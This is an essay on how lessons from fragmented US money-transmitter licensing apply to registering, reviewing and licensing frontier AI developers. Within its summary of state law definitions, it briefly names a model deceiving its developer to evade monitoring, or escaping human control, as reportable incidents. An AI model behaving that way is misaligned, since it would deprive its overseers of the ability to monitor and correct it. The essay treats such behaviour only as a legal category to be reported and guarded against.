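# Lessons from Fragmented Financial Licensing for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

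## What a license does and three ways licensing can go wrong

In the United States, a company that moves other people's money, such as a remittance service or a payment app, needs a license from almost every state where it has customers. New York also requires firms that deal in virtual currency to hold a separate license, the BitLicense. The system developed state by state, and regulators have worked hard since 2008 to reduce duplication. Governments now have to decide how to supervise developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A handful of firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models at great expense. If governments license these developers, will the problems of American financial licensing recur?

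The idea of licensing AI has gone in and out of favor. OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. An executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review program for new models but disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls that clause critical. By November, several Democrats in Congress were promoting a bill to require federal permits.

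New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which issues the BitLicense, also houses the state's new AI office, which had opened registration for large AI developers by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

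### Registration, license and approval

People use the word "license" loosely in this debate. For example, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one that would make developers "register with a government body", which would then set rules for them. Financial law distinguishes between terms such as "license" and "registration", and the choice among them determines how much power the regulator has.

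Registration is a duty to file information with a regulator who has no general power to refuse it. Money transmitters (non-bank firms that take money from one person to pay it to another or hold it for later use) must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. *Fastest Route to Market*, a guide for start-ups by the law firm Taft, describes the form as straightforward and reports that filing often takes only weeks. The hard part is the anti-money-laundering program that the firm must also run.

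The AI example is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Starting January 1, 2027, its provision *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Large frontier developers are those that train models using more than a set amount of computation and have annual revenue over $500 million. Although the requirement is worded like a license, the statement mostly lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the provision gives the office that receives it no power to reject a developer or cancel its filing.

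A license is permission that a firm must have before it may operate, and that the regulator can refuse, withdraw or attach conditions to. State money transmitter licenses are the standard financial example. The clearest AI example is still only a bill. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials to laboratories that want to work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology changes. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), also describes a pause on advanced development until the new regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

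Reviewing AI models differs from licensing firms because approval applies to a single product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for federal review of AI, defines approval as a requirement that a regulator accept experiments demonstrating a product's safety before a firm can legally market it. The precedents are the certification of aircraft types and of new drugs. Finance also requires some product approvals. For example, a company with a BitLicense needs written consent from DFS before it offers New Yorkers a new product.

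In the summer of 2026, the US government exercised something close to product approval over AI models without a statute creating it. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, assembles this sequence and calls it licensing. By the definitions here it is nearer to approval, since officials judged particular models and neither company needed permission to operate.

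The distinction between licensing a firm and approving its products matters because a well-run firm can make a dangerous product. Licensing lets the regulator check who runs the company, how much capital it has and whether its controls work. Product approval lets the regulator examine the product itself, but delays every release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors regulating the firm. It points out that American law does so in finance and insurance, where products change quickly, and that many AI risks, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, are not tied to any one model.

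### The parts of a license

Every licensing law starts with a trigger, the activity that brings a firm under the law. The trigger for money transmission is functional. A company that receives money and promises to deliver it to someone else, or to hold it for the customer's later use, is probably a money transmitter, whatever it calls itself.

The trigger is harder to write for AI. Lawmakers must choose which activity to license and how to identify a frontier developer. Smith divided development into three stages (assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it) and noted that a law could require a license for each, so Microsoft might hold one for its data centers while OpenAI held others for training and release. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, identified frontier developers by training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.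 Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's o1-mini, released the month of the veto, almost certainly fell below the threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They add that lawmakers would have to decide whether to count several quantities, including the computation used to generate artificial training data and the computation used in runs that fail and restart. They would rather use the developer's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. New York kept the 10²⁶ threshold, counts later rounds of training toward it, and added the revenue test.

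A state's entry conditions for a money transmitter typically include evidence of sufficient capital, a surety bond (a third party's guarantee to pay if the firm does not), a business plan, compliance manuals, and background checks on the people in control. Most of these address the risk that the firm will run out of money or that its managers will steal it. Smith suggests security against model theft and a verified program of testing for dangerous capabilities as possible entry conditions for AI developers.

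Continuing duties keep those conditions in force after entry. A licensed transmitter must maintain its capital and bond and file periodic reports. Such duties can also exist without a license. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the largest must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

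In an examination, the regulator looks for itself, as when state examiners inspect a money transmitter's records. The RAISE Act's reporting rules, by contrast, rely on documents that developers write. At the other extreme, the bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence would give the secretary complete access to a laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure.

The power to withdraw a license gives the other parts their force. A state that revokes a license closes the business within its borders, whereas a regulator that only keeps a register must rely on fines. New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the smallest revenue that brings a developer under the rule (other penalties in the Act are larger). A power to withdraw permission also needs an appeal. *Senate AI bill would let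 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a draft under negotiation that would let the government block the release of certain models and let the company contest the decision in federal court. Withdrawal also has a limit in AI that it does not have in finance. The government could get Fable and Mythos out of public use because Anthropic controlled access to them, but once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, revoking its license does not bring the copies back.

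### Why finance has two levels of regulator

American states have chartered banks since the 1780s. Congress added national banks under a federal supervisor in 1863 and 1864, partly to help pay for the Civil War, and left the state banks in place. After later crises it created the Federal Reserve (1913) and federal deposit insurance (1933), again without replacing the state regulators. Federal bank supervision applies to firms with bank charters or insured deposits, and money transmitters, which take in cash and send it on, have neither. A transmitter's collapse would hurt its own customers far more than the banking system, so regulating the business seemed a matter of local consumer protection, and from the early twentieth century states passed laws on firms that sold money orders or sent immigrants' savings abroad. In 1994 Congress, concerned about money laundering, required transmitters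 to register with the Treasury and urged but did not require the states to make their licensing laws uniform. It also strengthened the state system by making it a federal crime to run such a business without a required state license.

### Fragmentation, arbitrage and capture

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, lets workers in Ohio send part of their wages to relatives abroad. It does well and wants to open in ten more states.

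Licensing is fragmented when several regulators impose overlapping or inconsistent requirements on the same activity. Calder faces both, since ten departments investigate the same chief executive and require different amounts of capital, different bonds and different documents. An online system now lets Calder file with many states through one portal, but Taft notes that it has not done much to standardize what the states require. Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee a similar problem for AI, in which states with similar-looking laws count training computation differently, so the law covers a model in one state but not in another. Overlap can also help, because examiners in Texas may find a problem in Calder's accounts that Ohio's examiners missed.

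Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a weaker rule or regulator applies to the same activity. Calder can't avoid a state's licensing rules by moving its headquarters, because each state licenses firms that serve its residents. So it signs up with a bank, which formally moves the money while Calder supplies the app, and the customer notices no change. This is arbitrage if the bank and its supervisors watch Calder less closely than the states would have, because the customer then carries the same risk with less protection. Otherwise, Calder has only picked a different lawful structure. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a model just under a computation threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn.

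Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. Suppose that ten years on, Calder holds licenses almost everywhere, and a legislature proposes raising the minimum capital requirement tenfold. Calder's lobbyists support the increase because Calder has the money and two new rivals do not. The officials who deal with Calder every week, some of whom hope to work there, also support it. This support doesn't prove capture, which would take evidence of how the rule affects the public. If the old minimum left customers exposed, the new one is sound regulation that happens to suit Calder. If customers were already safe, they will pay higher fees for nothing, and the rule is a case of capture.

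The same caution applies to AI. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at a 2023 Senate hearing where licensing was a leading proposal, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* objected that compliance costs would keep competitors out. The group campaigns against regulation in general, and its objection was a prediction. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a more concrete complaint. The White House finalized its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The big companies have read it, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Incumbents that know the test have an advantage over rivals that don't, even if nobody lobbied for it. Outsiders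 cannot judge whether the rules favor the large firms. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October even which models the rules cover. The Center for American Progress fears abuse by the government instead, with a president holding back one company's model while a favored competitor releases its own.

Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. Under mutual recognition, a license from one jurisdiction is accepted in the others, so Calder applies once and avoids the nine repeated investigations. But it will now apply wherever the conditions are lightest, and a state that wants the fees and the jobs has a reason to lighten them. A customer in Texas ends up relying on examiners whom Calder chose, with no second review by another state. One national regulator would end the shopping, but Calder would have only one agency to win over, and no other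 regulator would back that agency up if it failed. Broader definitions would cover the arrangement with the bank, but they would also add legal work, and Calder can spread the cost over millions of customers while a start-up cannot. Smith saw the same problem in AI, where loopholes could leave dangerous gaps and sprawling rules could entrench a few powerful companies. The severity of the problem depends on how much the jurisdictions differ. If every state enforced the same minimum, Calder would gain little by shopping around.

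### The limits of the comparison

Financial history is good evidence about how regulators divide work, what companies do when two rules differ, and who ends up paying for compliance, because little of that is specific to finance. But hundreds of firms transmit money, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American developers at the frontier. Such large companies could probably handle fifty applications more easily than Calder could, and a regulator with so few firms to watch might find it harder to stay independent of them.

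The record of money transmitters has no bearing on whether anyone can measure the safety of an AI system. An examiner can compare what a transmitter owes its customers with what it holds and calculate any shortfall. *Certified Safe* lists, among the main obstacles to approving AI models, the lack of a complete set of requirements that a developer could demonstrate and of reliable experiments for each one. Smith, writing in January 2024, called the science of AI evaluation "very much in its infancy", and in July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan still found great uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause alarm. Those judgments predate the models of 2026, and people who work in AI testing would need to update them. A regulator could borrow the best procedures in finance and still license an unsafe developer if its tests missed the danger.

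## How frontier AI developers are registered and reviewed today

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a company to hold a license before it develops a frontier model. Three states require developers to publish safety documents, and two of them also require the largest developers to register. Federal officials have nonetheless held back particular models. The state laws and the federal actions both followed a 2023 debate in which licensing was the leading idea.

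### From licensing to disclosure

Altman made the licensing proposal famous on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for independent audits of whether models met safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

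*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, described a system in which experts would write safety standards and developers would register with the government and report to it, so that officials could see what the industry was building. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to licensing, with licensing reserved for the riskiest activities. The paper gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold for identifying risky models before anyone had tested them. Its two dozen authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

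In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing AI developers in a one-page legislative framework that Congress never enacted. Developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would register with an independent oversight body that could audit them. This registration would have been a license, because developers could keep their permission only by maintaining programs for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

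President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Altman, who had earlier favored requiring government permission, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous. States then wrote laws that kept the threshold and the reporting from the 2023 proposals but left out the license.

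### Three states with the same definitions

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a way to build public trust while the industry kept innovating.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act that December, but in a memorandum the same day she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It borrows key definitions from California but differs markedly in other provisions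 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws define their main terms in nearly identical words. A company that crosses the 10²⁶ threshold is a frontier developer, and one that also meets the $500 million revenue test is a large frontier developer. All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading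 its developer's or user's control. Biased hiring decisions and bad medical advice fall outside the definition.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception counts even if it harms nobody, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to injury, death or some larger catastrophe. None of the three states would therefore require an incident report if a foreign intelligence service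 stole a developer's most dangerous model but nobody had yet been harmed.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it every year, and if they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. California, Illinois and New York also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which stay confidential. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the states do not prescribe how safe a model has to be. New York is slightly more demanding, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

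The main penalties apply only to large developers. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue whose model crosses the computing threshold must report a critical incident in all three states, but the penalties for failing to report do not apply to it.

Most differences among the laws are administrative. This comparison draws on the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text of the California law.

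| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DFS, through its AI office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
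| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Before operating; renewal every two years | Before operating; renewal every year |
| Fee (large developers) | None | Share of the office's costs | Share of the agency's costs |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Same as New York |

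Lawyers disagree about how well these laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized and treats them as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The current texts better support the first view. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and it can write one framework for all three states. It will have to file similar paperwork with three agencies, much as money transmitters do with many more, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford that.

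The three states' laws may not stay aligned, because no mechanism keeps them consistent. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's AI office begins yearly reports, with any proposed amendments, in 2028, and the Illinois agency follows in 2029. If one legislature acts on the advice and the others do not, the same model could count as frontier in California but not in New York.

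California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. In Illinois, a developer that complies with a suitable federal standard, which must include independent audits, satisfies the state's whole act.

### What the Illinois audit checks

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require this. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

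The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and internal risk. If a company's framework promises a test for biological weapons knowledge before each release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, the auditor should catch that. But a company whose framework never promised the test can release the same model without it and still pass the audit. An auditor may recommend better policies for compliance but has no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough.

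An AI developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor, with no state role in the choice. The auditor needs only "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Money transmitters, by contrast, are inspected by state examiners who work for the regulator. Public companies also choose and pay their own accountants, but Congress created a federal board in 2002 to inspect those accountants, and AI auditors will have no equivalent oversight.

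### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York assigned its frontier AI law to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which has long decided which financial firms may operate. According to the law firm Ogletree, Governor Hochul announced the department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire on September 21, only seven weeks before DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS now oversees AI developers that have nothing to do with finance.

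DIGIT receives filings, writes rules and can fine a developer for a missing or false disclosure statement or an unpaid fee. For other violations, such as a developer breaking its own framework or hiding an incident, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has to sue. On November 17, James announced a unit for these cases. According to EconoTimes, she chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring staff.

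A privately held developer must list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only holders of 50 percent or more, so a company will usually tell the office less about its ownership after going public. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially.

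None of that concerns the safety of the developer's models. The developer publishes the framework on its website, although DIGIT may consider requiring a copy. DIGIT learns about danger from incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, both of which the act exempts from New York's public records law. DIGIT may send them to other government bodies, which gives a legal basis to Narayan's proposal that New York share them with other states.

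Large developers fund the office by paying "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the act, but the act does not specify whether DFS should divide that cost equally, by revenue or in some other way. If the office cost $8 million a year and eight developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. If four of them dropped below the revenue threshold, the other four would pay double. DFS already funds its supervision of banks and insurers by charging those firms, but it spreads the cost over a far larger group.

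### Registration or license?

New York's ban on operating without a current statement is a registration requirement backed by a daily fine, not a licensing requirement, because no official decides whether a developer is fit to operate. The act sets no standard of fitness, and a developer meets the condition by filing and paying. Even if a company's model has already caused a critical safety incident, DIGIT must put the company on the public list if it completes the form truthfully and pays its share, and the act contains no procedure for removing it.

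DFS created the BitLicense by regulation, but it probably could not turn the required statement into a license the same way. DIGIT may write rules to implement the RAISE Act, decide what information the statement must contain, and consider extra reporting and publication duties. Setting conditions that a developer must meet to stay in business would go well beyond those powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a smoking ban by state health officials because they had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, and a license created by DIGIT would probably fail for the same reason. The office is more likely to require longer filings.

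The attorney general has a stronger tool in a general New York statute that lets her ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. Because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place, a court might order a developer that refused to register for months to stop operating frontier models in the state. The order would enforce the duty to file, however, so the developer could remove the ground for it by filing.

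New York may soon require more than registration. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would let regulators scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent, state-licensed audits and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use. Under the proposal, the state would license the audits but not the developers. Limiting computing resources would be a bigger change because it would give officials a say in what developers may build. Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in late November, while signing a ban on toys with AI chatbots, Hochul promised that AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address.

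### Federal review of individual models

The federal government reviews the models themselves. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the administration calls its review program voluntary. If it is, a developer submits a model by agreement and should be free to release it whatever the reviewers think.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable followed ten days later, and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came two weeks after that. The Center for American Progress's case for calling this licensing does not depend on the order's wording, because a company that has just seen a rival lose two products has good reason to treat an official request as an instruction. OpenAI did wait for permission.

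Defenders of the administration's account can reply that OpenAI agreed to the delay and that the controls on Anthropic rested on older powers, separate from the review program. The sequence of events also doesn't show OpenAI's motives, since the company may have shared the government's concerns about its model. It would be clearer that compliance is voluntary if a developer refused a request, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. Until that happens, "voluntary" is a better description of the order than of the position of a company that receives such a request.

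Export controls are a kind of licensing. Once the Commerce Department controls an item, a company may need a license to send it abroad. Under long-standing rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A public chatbot has users in many countries, and its operator rarely knows their citizenship, so strict controls on the underlying model can amount to a ban on offering the chatbot to the public. The license requirement covers only the controlled item, so the company can still sell its other models.

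A developer also has little recourse against such controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most public-notice requirements and from the ordinary route for challenging a federal agency in court. By contrast, a money transmitter that loses its state license can normally get a hearing.

The program is hard to classify while the White House's August framework remains unpublished. The framework might settle whether reviewers can block a release, which would make the program product approval, or only advise, which would make it voluntary testing.

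So far, the states have registered companies and the federal government has reviewed models, but neither has done both. Full licensing exists only in proposals, such as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and the bill for a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

| Regime | What a developer must do | Can officials refuse? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish safety documents and report incidents | No | Disclosure duties, without registration |
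| New York RAISE Act | The same; large developers also file a statement and pay a fee before operating | No | Registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, with yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | No | Registration with an outside audit |
| Federal review program, June 2026 | Nothing, according to the order | Not under the order; the August framework is unpublished | Officially voluntary testing |
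| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Obtain the Commerce Department's permission for controlled exports | Yes | Product approval in effect |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Hold back a broad release at the government's request | Not formally | Informal product approval |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 (never enacted) | Obtain permission from an oversight body and keep meeting its conditions | Yes | License |

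## Money transmitter licensing state by state and what it costs

Money transmission shows what full licensing involves when many states do it separately. Calder, the fictional company that sends Ohio workers' wages to relatives abroad, needs permission from 49 states, the District of Columbia and three territories to serve the whole country. It must also register with the federal government.

### Federal registration

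Calder files one electronic form with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) to register as a money services business, a category that also includes check cashers and currency exchangers. It must file within 180 days of opening and renew every two years. *Fatal Fragments* (Lo 2016), a study of how licensing laws affect payment start-ups, notes that FinCEN requires no bond, license fee, minimum net worth or background checks. More than 30,000 businesses had registered as money transmitters at the time of the study.

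Calder must also run an anti-money-laundering program with written policies, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent review, though FinCEN does not require an outside accountant for the review. Calder builds the program once and can show it to every state examiner who asks, so the duplication starts with the state licenses.

### The state application

Calder can submit most of its applications through NMLS, the states' shared online system, although Taft notes that Florida and New Jersey run their own. Each state then reviews the application and makes its own decision. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, likens this review to a first examination. According to CSBS's *The Reality of Money Transmission*, a 2024 defense of the state system, officials check the company's internal controls, trace how customers' money moves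 between accounts, and run criminal and credit checks on the people in charge.

State applications also require a company to disclose whether any other regulator has refused it a license, so it must report a refusal in one state when it applies in others. FaceCash, a California start-up that let shoppers pay by showing a barcode on their phones, ran into this problem after California extended its licensing law to domestic transfers in 2010. The company wanted a license, but by its own account the regulator would not say how much money it needed to qualify. It was afraid to apply and be refused, and Lo reports that it soon went out of business.

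States protect Calder's customers through financial requirements. If Calder holds $1 million that customers have paid in and their relatives have not yet collected, it must keep at least $1 million in permissible investments, which are assets the state accepts as safe, such as bank deposits and Treasury bills. It must also have a minimum net worth, so that losses fall on its owners before its customers. Some states set that minimum at $1 million or more, according to Pay Magazine (2014).

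The surety bond is the last resort, and an insurer that pays customers under it may try to recover the money from Calder. Lo cites yearly premiums of 2 to 7 percent, so a $500,000 bond would cost Calder $10,000 to $35,000 a year. An insurer may also ask for collateral if it doubts a young company.

Once licensed, Calder files a financial report every quarter, renews every license each year and undergoes state examinations. State officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for its 2018 report on financial technology that they examine each transmitter at least every three years, and one with 40 or more state licenses at least every 14 months. States sometimes examine a company together, two or three times a year. Otherwise, as many as 30 state regulators may examine the same company in one year.

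### How the states differed

Lo compared the rules of the five most populous states as of early 2016. The bond figures come from a 50-state survey that the law firm Paul Hastings published in 2013.

| State | Minimum bond | Does a firm that collects payments as the seller's agent need a license? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $500,000 | No, by statute |
| Texas | $300,000 | No, if a written contract makes it the seller's agent |
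| California | $250,000 | No, by a statute amended in 2014 |
| Illinois | $100,000 | No general exemption, but the regulator stopped requiring licenses from third-party payment processors in 2015 |
| Florida | $50,000 | Yes, as far as Lo could find |

The last column matters to any company that handles payments as a sideline. Suppose Calder starts collecting rent under contracts that make it the landlords' agent. A tenant who has paid Calder has paid the rent, even if Calder goes bankrupt the next day, so the tenant has little need for the protection of a license. New York exempted such a service for that reason, while Florida appears to have required a license.

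States also disagreed about what counted as money. In 2014 the Texas Department of Banking decided that virtual currencies were not money under the state's licensing law, so a company that dealt only in them did not need a license there. New York instead created a license for virtual currency businesses, the BitLicense.

New York's minimum bond was ten times Florida's, but Florida required audited accounts and a designated compliance officer, and New York required neither. Calder would have to satisfy both states' rules, and it would have to buy the larger bond in New York even if most of its customers lived in Florida.

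The rules on permissible investments varied as well. A survey of all 50 states, reported in Awrey's *Bad Money* (2020), found that many let transmitters back customers' money with corporate bonds, mortgage-backed securities, listed shares and even loans to affiliated companies. A model law that CSBS approved in 2021 has narrowed these differences, but *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three lawyers at Morrison Cohen, still finds a patchwork because states changed the text when they adopted it.

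### Montana, the state without a license

Unlike other states, Montana has never passed a money transmitter law, and no federal law obliges it to. Calder can therefore serve customers there with only its federal registration. In March 2023 the state's banking division sent transmitters a letter asking for detailed business plans, including diagrams of how customers' money would move. McDermott Will & Emery, in *Montana Pump Fakes a Requirement for Money Transmitters*, found no statute that let the division punish a company for ignoring the letter. The division soon withdrew it. In a February 2026 presentation on possible rules for cryptocurrency ATMs, Madsen and Wenzel (2026) noted that the state still had no transmitter license.

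Montanans still get some protection from other states' rules. A state that licenses Calder requires it to hold safe assets against all its customers' money, wherever they live, so Texas's rules also protect a family in Billings. But that family has no Montana bond to claim on and no Montana licensing examiner to complain to. AI laws have a similar spillover, because the safety frameworks that California requires are public and people in the 47 states without such a law can read them too.

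### When a missing license is a federal crime

If Calder gets a state's definition wrong, its founders may have committed a federal crime. Section 1960 of title 18 of the US Code punishes anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business with up to five years in prison. A business is unlicensed under this law if any one of the following is true:

- It lacks a license in a state that makes unlicensed transmission a crime.
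- It has not registered with FinCEN as federal law requires.
- It moves money that it knows comes from crime or will pay for crime.

In the first case, prosecutors must prove only that the defendant knowingly ran the business, not that the defendant knew about the license requirement.

The federal crime therefore depends on 49 different state laws. The exemption protects Calder's founders if they offer the rent service in New York, but in Florida, which treats unlicensed transmission as a crime, they could face state charges and then a federal charge for the same conduct. A state can widen or narrow the federal crime by changing its own definition, without a vote in Congress.

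Prosecutions of honest start-ups are uncommon, and Lo reports that state regulators often issue only fines and orders to stop. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring licensing charges in digital-asset cases unless the defendant knew of the requirement and deliberately broke it. That instruction doesn't cover Calder, which sends dollars. Calder's lawyers would still want a written opinion on every state before launch, which adds to the cost of nationwide coverage.

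The state AI laws have no such federal backing, and a developer that breaks them mainly risks a civil penalty. If Congress made it a federal felony to develop a frontier model without a required state permit, the same engineers could be committing this crime in a state that counts the computation used in failed training runs and complying fully in a state that doesn't.

### What nationwide coverage costs

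GAO published the widest estimate. Its interviewees said that getting every state license generally costs a payments company or online lender $1 million to $30 million, including legal fees, bonds and direct regulatory costs. An investor in start-ups told GAO that one of its companies had spent half its venture capital on licenses. Another company, based in the United States, served only customers abroad because the licenses cost too much.

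Lo's figures for nationwide licensing are much lower, at nearly $180,000 up front plus about $140,000 a year, but they leave out lawyers, audited accounts and the anti-money-laundering program. Even on these figures, the first year would have used up about a third of the roughly $1 million that a typical start-up raised in its first investment round in 2014.

Neither estimate is precise. GAO repeated what interested parties told it and gave no breakdown, and its upper figure would be far less alarming if it counted the full value of the bonds rather than the premiums. Lo does not identify who produced the $180,000 and $140,000 figures. Both estimates also measure the whole cost of licensing, which is more than the cost of fragmentation, because a single national license would still require lawyers, a bond and audited accounts. Nobody has published how much Calder would save by applying once.

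More recent accounts describe the burden but don't estimate its cost. Taft reports that California and New York have traditionally taken up to a year or longer to review an application. The Morrison Cohen lawyers describe companies that launch products in only some states because the same business may need a license in one state but not another. Government Technology's *State Regulators Take Steps to Streamline Licensing for Fintech Firms* reported in 2018 that an agreement among seven states could save companies up to two years by reducing duplication if all 50 states joined.

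Lo's article gives limited evidence that the system closes start-ups, although its title calls the system fatal to them. In January 2013 Illinois ordered five unlicensed companies to stop, and only one of them seems to have closed. As Lo acknowledges, this count misses founders who looked at the requirements and never started a company. It still suggests that companies that already have customers can usually afford to comply.

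### What customers got when Sigue failed

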